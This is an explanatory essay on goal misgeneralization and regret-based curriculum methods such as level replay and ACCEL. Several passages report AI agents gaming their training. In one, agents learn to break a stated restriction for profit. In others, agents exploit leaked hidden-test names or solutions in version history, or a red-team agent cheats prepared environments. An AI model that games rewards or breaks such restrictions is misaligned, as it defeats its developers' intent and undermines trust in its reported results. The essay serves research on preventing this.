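The success rate matters most, and a designer can estimate it before the main run. Lyu and colleagues did so with 4,000 sampled answers per starting model, about 5% of what a training run produces. But the rate changes during training. Their winning patterns earned rewards 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast as the starting rates implied, because each reward made the pattern more common. An agent that learns the proxy early may instead succeed less often on disambiguating levels than it did at the start of training.

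The requirement of 500 rewards may not hold for mazes either. At a share of 1%, fixed sampling succeeded in Cheese on a Dish but failed in Cheese in the Corner, although both had the same number of disambiguating levels. The requirement fits both results only if the success rate was above 3.2% in the first task and below it in the second, and nobody has measured either rate.

Exposure also predicts only what a model learns first. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded two patterns, one that the model produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. The more frequent pattern dominated at first in all four, but in three of them the pattern accepted more often had replaced it by the end. This is encouraging for designers, since the intended goal is rewarded more reliably than the proxy whenever α is above zero. But in the fourth run, the pattern accepted more often had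 disappeared from the model's answers by the end, so it could no longer be rewarded.

### Mixtures of tasks for language models

Few experiments have varied the share of a language model's training tasks in which a shortcut is not rewarded. The closest match is still Yang and colleagues' experiment, in which the needless searches stopped once 30% of the cued questions were mathematical.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) varied the share of training tasks in which an agent could earn more by breaking a stated restriction. The remaining tasks had no such conflict. Agents trained only on conflict tasks broke the restriction profitably in 81.3% of 48 test attempts with one kind of resource. After the same amount of training, agents trained on a mixture with 25% conflict tasks did so in 18.8% of attempts. With continued training, the agents trained on the 25% mixture reached 97.9% with the first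 resource and 83.3% with another.

The ordinary tasks only delayed the shortcut, because they never removed the reward for taking it. An agent that can tell the two kinds of task apart gets the most reward by behaving well in the ordinary tasks and breaking the rule in the others. The ordinary tasks are therefore not disambiguating levels, and adding more of them can't replace a reward that penalizes the violation.

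A mixture can also fail because the model has no suitable behaviour for training to select. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. The same questions appear under both labels. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on B questions.

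The share of B questions was fixed at zero, but the paper's simplified theory suggests what other shares would do. It treats training as changing the weights of a fixed set of policies. A policy whose average reward is below the highest fades away, and if several tie for the highest, those with more weight at the start pull further ahead. Let a be the accuracy of any policy on the questions it answers, and α the share of B questions:

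Alice: (1 − α) · a

Bob: α · a

a policy that answers both: a

If the model starts with some tendency to answer both A and B questions, that policy eventually wins at any share of B questions above zero. If the model starts with only the Alice and Bob policies, Alice wins until B questions exceed half of the data, and then Bob does, so no share produces a model that answers everything. Real training can also create new policies, so the theory is probably too pessimistic about the second case.

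Yang and colleagues kept the mixture the same and changed the reward. A judge model checked every tool call, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one. The strongest cue had raised needless searches on easier maths problems by 39.2 percentage points. The penalty reduced that increase to zero, even though no maths problem in training carried the cue. The designer still had to know which habit to look for, as with a planned share.

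### Seeking the levels with the highest regret

*Unsupervised environment design* is the name for methods in which a program chooses the training levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes them as a game between a teacher, which generates levels, and a student, which learns to play them. Domain randomization is the special case where the teacher has no preference among levels. The teacher in the work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is an adversary that prefers high regret:

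regret on a level = best achievable return − the policy's return

A mouse that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. An adversary that selects levels for high regret will therefore pick disambiguating levels without knowing the proxy.

The aim of this kind of training is minimax expected regret, which means finding the policy whose regret is lowest on the levels that are worst for it. Theorem 2 says that if a policy comes within ε of this aim, its average return is within ε of the best possible in any deployment that uses levels from the same space. The proof is a chain of two inequalities:

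regret in deployment ≤ worst-case regret ≤ lowest possible worst-case regret + ε

The first holds because the adversary could have chosen the deployment levels. If the policy sees the whole level, one policy can play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Regret in deployment is therefore at most ε.

This bound does not depend on α or the proxy. An agent within 0.02 of minimax regret can lose at most 0.02 in deployment, whereas under Theorem 1 an agent within 0.02 of the best average return could lose more than half of the available return. If the adversary falls short of the worst case by η, the limit rises only by η, to ε + η.

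But the same ε is much harder to reach with minimax regret. An agent judged on average return can make up for a few failures with many successes, but for minimax regret it has to come within 0.02 of the best return on every level. A mouse that misses the cheese in one part of the maze fails this condition. Under the theorem, the designer doesn't have to choose α, but training has to succeed on every level, and the theorem doesn't show how to achieve that.

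### How level replay and ACCEL work

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that approximate the ideal adversary. The version of prioritized level replay they used keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels.

1. The program draws 256 new levels from the training distribution. The agent plays them but doesn't train on them.
2. The program estimates the agent's regret on each level and keeps the levels with the highest regret in the buffer.
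3. In about one round out of three, the program instead takes levels from the buffer, favouring those with the highest regret. The agent trains on these with PPO, and the program updates their regret estimates.

ACCEL, whose full name is "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", trains in every second round on average and adds a further step.

4. After each training round, the program makes 12 small random changes to every level it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. The agent plays the edited levels, and the program keeps those with high regret.

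Replay can only repeat levels already drawn from the training distribution, whereas ACCEL can turn one disambiguating level into many similar ones. At the lowest share tested, 0.001%, ACCEL would draw only about 16 disambiguating levels over 200 million training steps. Fixed sampling would draw about as many, but the agent would train on each for only one round.

Both methods need a regret estimate, and the researchers tried two. The first uses the exact best return, which they found by solving each maze with a search algorithm. This is possible in a small grid but not in most real tasks. The second instead uses the highest return the agent has achieved on the level.

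### How much the search helped

Both methods trained on disambiguating levels more often than fixed sampling did in every setting except Keys and Chests with the second estimate. The share of these levels still fell as α fell, because the adversary had fewer of them to draw on.

In Cheese in the Corner, where fixed sampling needed a share of about 10%, both methods succeeded at 1% with either estimate, and some combinations succeeded at lower shares. If the mouse needs about 10% however the levels are chosen, the search must have raised the share at least tenfold. ACCEL with exact regret did best, succeeding in all three tasks at every positive share tested, including 0.001%. Replay with the second estimate was the least robust combination overall.

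Longer training with fixed sampling did not make up the difference. In Cheese on a Dish at shares below 0.1%, 1.5 billion steps of fixed sampling gave worse results than most regret-based runs achieved in 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as much computing time per step (80 minutes instead of 40 for a standard run), far less than the 7.5-fold increase from training longer.

The search also coped better with a conspicuous proxy. Extra dish channels had made fixed sampling much more likely to fail but hardly affected the regret-based methods. The adversary raised the share by about the same amount however many channels the dish had. A fixed share that is enough for one proxy may be too small for a more visible one, whereas the adversary responds to how badly the agent is doing.

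In these experiments, ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests, so they couldn't turn an ordinary level into a disambiguating one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then lifted this restriction. In one version, the last of the 12 edits put the cheese in a random place, or made either keys or chests scarce, chosen by a coin flip. This version filled ACCEL's buffer with disambiguating levels and prevented misgeneralization even at α = 0.

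That result still depended on some knowledge of the task, because somebody had to include the cheese's position among the things the program could change. Another version also moved the cheese but put it back in the corner with probability 1 − α. It did worse than the version of ACCEL that never moved the cheese, because it kept turning the disambiguating levels it had found back into ordinary ones. A designer who uses ACCEL therefore doesn't need to name the proxy, but must still let the edits vary whatever separates the proxy from the intended goal.

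### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the second estimate did worse than fixed sampling. An invented example shows how the estimate can mislead the adversary. The mouse can open three chests in each maze below, and the numbers are undiscounted.

| | Maze with 10 chests | Maze with 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Chests opened now, on average | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Most chests opened so far | 3 | 1 |
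| Estimated regret | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| True regret | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The maze with few chests is the disambiguating one, and it has nearly four times as much true regret as the other maze, but the adversary would choose the other maze. A low success rate on disambiguating levels therefore hampers the search for high-regret levels as well as the use of a planned share.

ACCEL did well in this task when it used exact regret. To calculate that regret, the program had to compare 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests for every maze. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that common estimates of regret miss challenging levels, and that the problem worsens as environments grow. Their replacement estimate, based on negative advantages, found such levels more reliably, but they tested it for skill, not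 for goal misgeneralization.

*Dreaming in Code* uses a different criterion, called learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not yet reliably. *SENTINEL* (2026) similarly generates tasks aimed at the weaknesses of language-model agents. In two of its three task areas, the pass rate on the original tasks rose to about 85% and 70% during training, while the pass rate on the generated tasks stayed closer to 50%. The agent learns most from mixed results, as it does with groups of attempts in GRPO. But if the agent has only ever tried the proxy on a level, its success rate there may be zero, and a program that selects levels by learnability would skip it.

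### Levels that nobody can improve on

High regret doesn't always mean the agent has something to learn. In an example from *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024), some levels are T-junctions with the goal hidden in one arm. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and choosing the other arm gives −1. An agent that always goes left has a regret of 2 whenever the goal is on the right. Choosing at random minimizes its worst-case regret but still leaves a regret of 1 wherever the goal is.

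The other levels are ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal. The agent could learn to solve all of them, but its regret on them cannot exceed 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-junctions, from which the agent has nothing more to learn, and may never show it a maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

If the mazes included the disambiguating levels, the agent could keep its proxy goal indefinitely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of Theorem 2 for levels that the agent can see only in part. This version adds to ε the difference between the unavoidable regret on the worst levels and the unavoidable regret in deployment. Here the difference is 1 − 0 = 1, which is more than the 0.9 reward for solving a maze, so an agent that never solves a maze would still satisfy the guarantee. The mice in their experiments saw the whole grid and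 weren't affected. A CoinRun agent sees only the part of the level around it, so stagnation is at least possible there.

As a remedy, Beukman and colleagues propose repeating the search. Once the agent can't reduce its worst regret any further, a new adversary chooses among the remaining levels, while the agent keeps its behaviour in situations it met on the earlier levels. In tests with a lot of unavoidable regret, this did significantly better than standard regret-based training.

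A simpler adversary chooses the levels on which the agent's return is lowest, without comparing it with the best possible return. This approach, called maximin, performed very badly in the mazes, because the easiest way to keep the return low is to choose unsolvable levels. In Cheese in the Corner, mazes with unreachable cheese made up about 80% of the buffer in most settings, compared with 18% of the ordinary levels that the generator produced. The agents then received so little reward that they failed even on ordinary levels. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, and the regret-based methods quickly removed such mazes from their buffers.

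### Reweighting without group labels

Supervised upweighting and subsampling have the same purpose as these adversaries, but they require a group label for every example. For Waterbirds, somebody has to record the background of every training picture as well as the bird. A regret-based method needs no such label, because it ranks levels by how badly the agent does on them.

It could be easier to identify which training examples need more weight for a classifier than for an agent. Every picture has a correct answer, so the loss on a picture measures how far the model falls short of the best possible result. Some supervised methods therefore upweight the examples that a first model got wrong. A low return on a level is more ambiguous, since the level may be impossible or may offer little reward.

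Replay may also bring back the problem of memorization. At a share of 0.001%, level replay would find about 31 disambiguating levels in 200 million steps and could train on them repeatedly, much as upweighting repeats a few minority pictures. ACCEL edits the walls and starting points, which makes each maze harder to memorize. This might be one reason ACCEL did better at low shares, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain the difference by its ability to multiply the levels it finds.

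### Rewards have to be right on rare levels

Both approaches need the reward function to be correct on disambiguating levels, and an error there does more damage when the program searches for levels with high regret. Suppose a bug in 0.1% of mazes rewards the mouse for touching a wall instead of reaching the cheese. Under fixed sampling, a mouse that always goes for the cheese loses at most 0.1% of the available reward and will probably keep doing so. An adversary with an accurate estimator would estimate high regret in those mazes and choose them often, which would teach the mouse to touch walls. Mislabeled pictures cause a similar problem for a classifier trained on its own mistakes.

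Such errors are common in the tasks used to train language models. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the training run, despite an audit beforehand. One public set of programming tasks revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another exposed the correct solution through the project's version history. A third lacked the reference programs that 982 of its tasks needed.

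Developers have begun to use agents to search for these errors. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a dedicated agent tried to cheat in each prepared environment. It found many exploits that the developers had not seen during training, and they repaired the environments and ran the agent again. As in ACCEL, a program looks for rare cases where the reward does not match the intention, but here the developers correct the reward instead of training on the case unchanged.

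Checking the repairs is difficult too. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a language model judged whether new tests would block a known exploit. Of its yes answers, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and 30 of those were wrong. Only one of the seven exploitable tasks it marked as repaired had actually been repaired.
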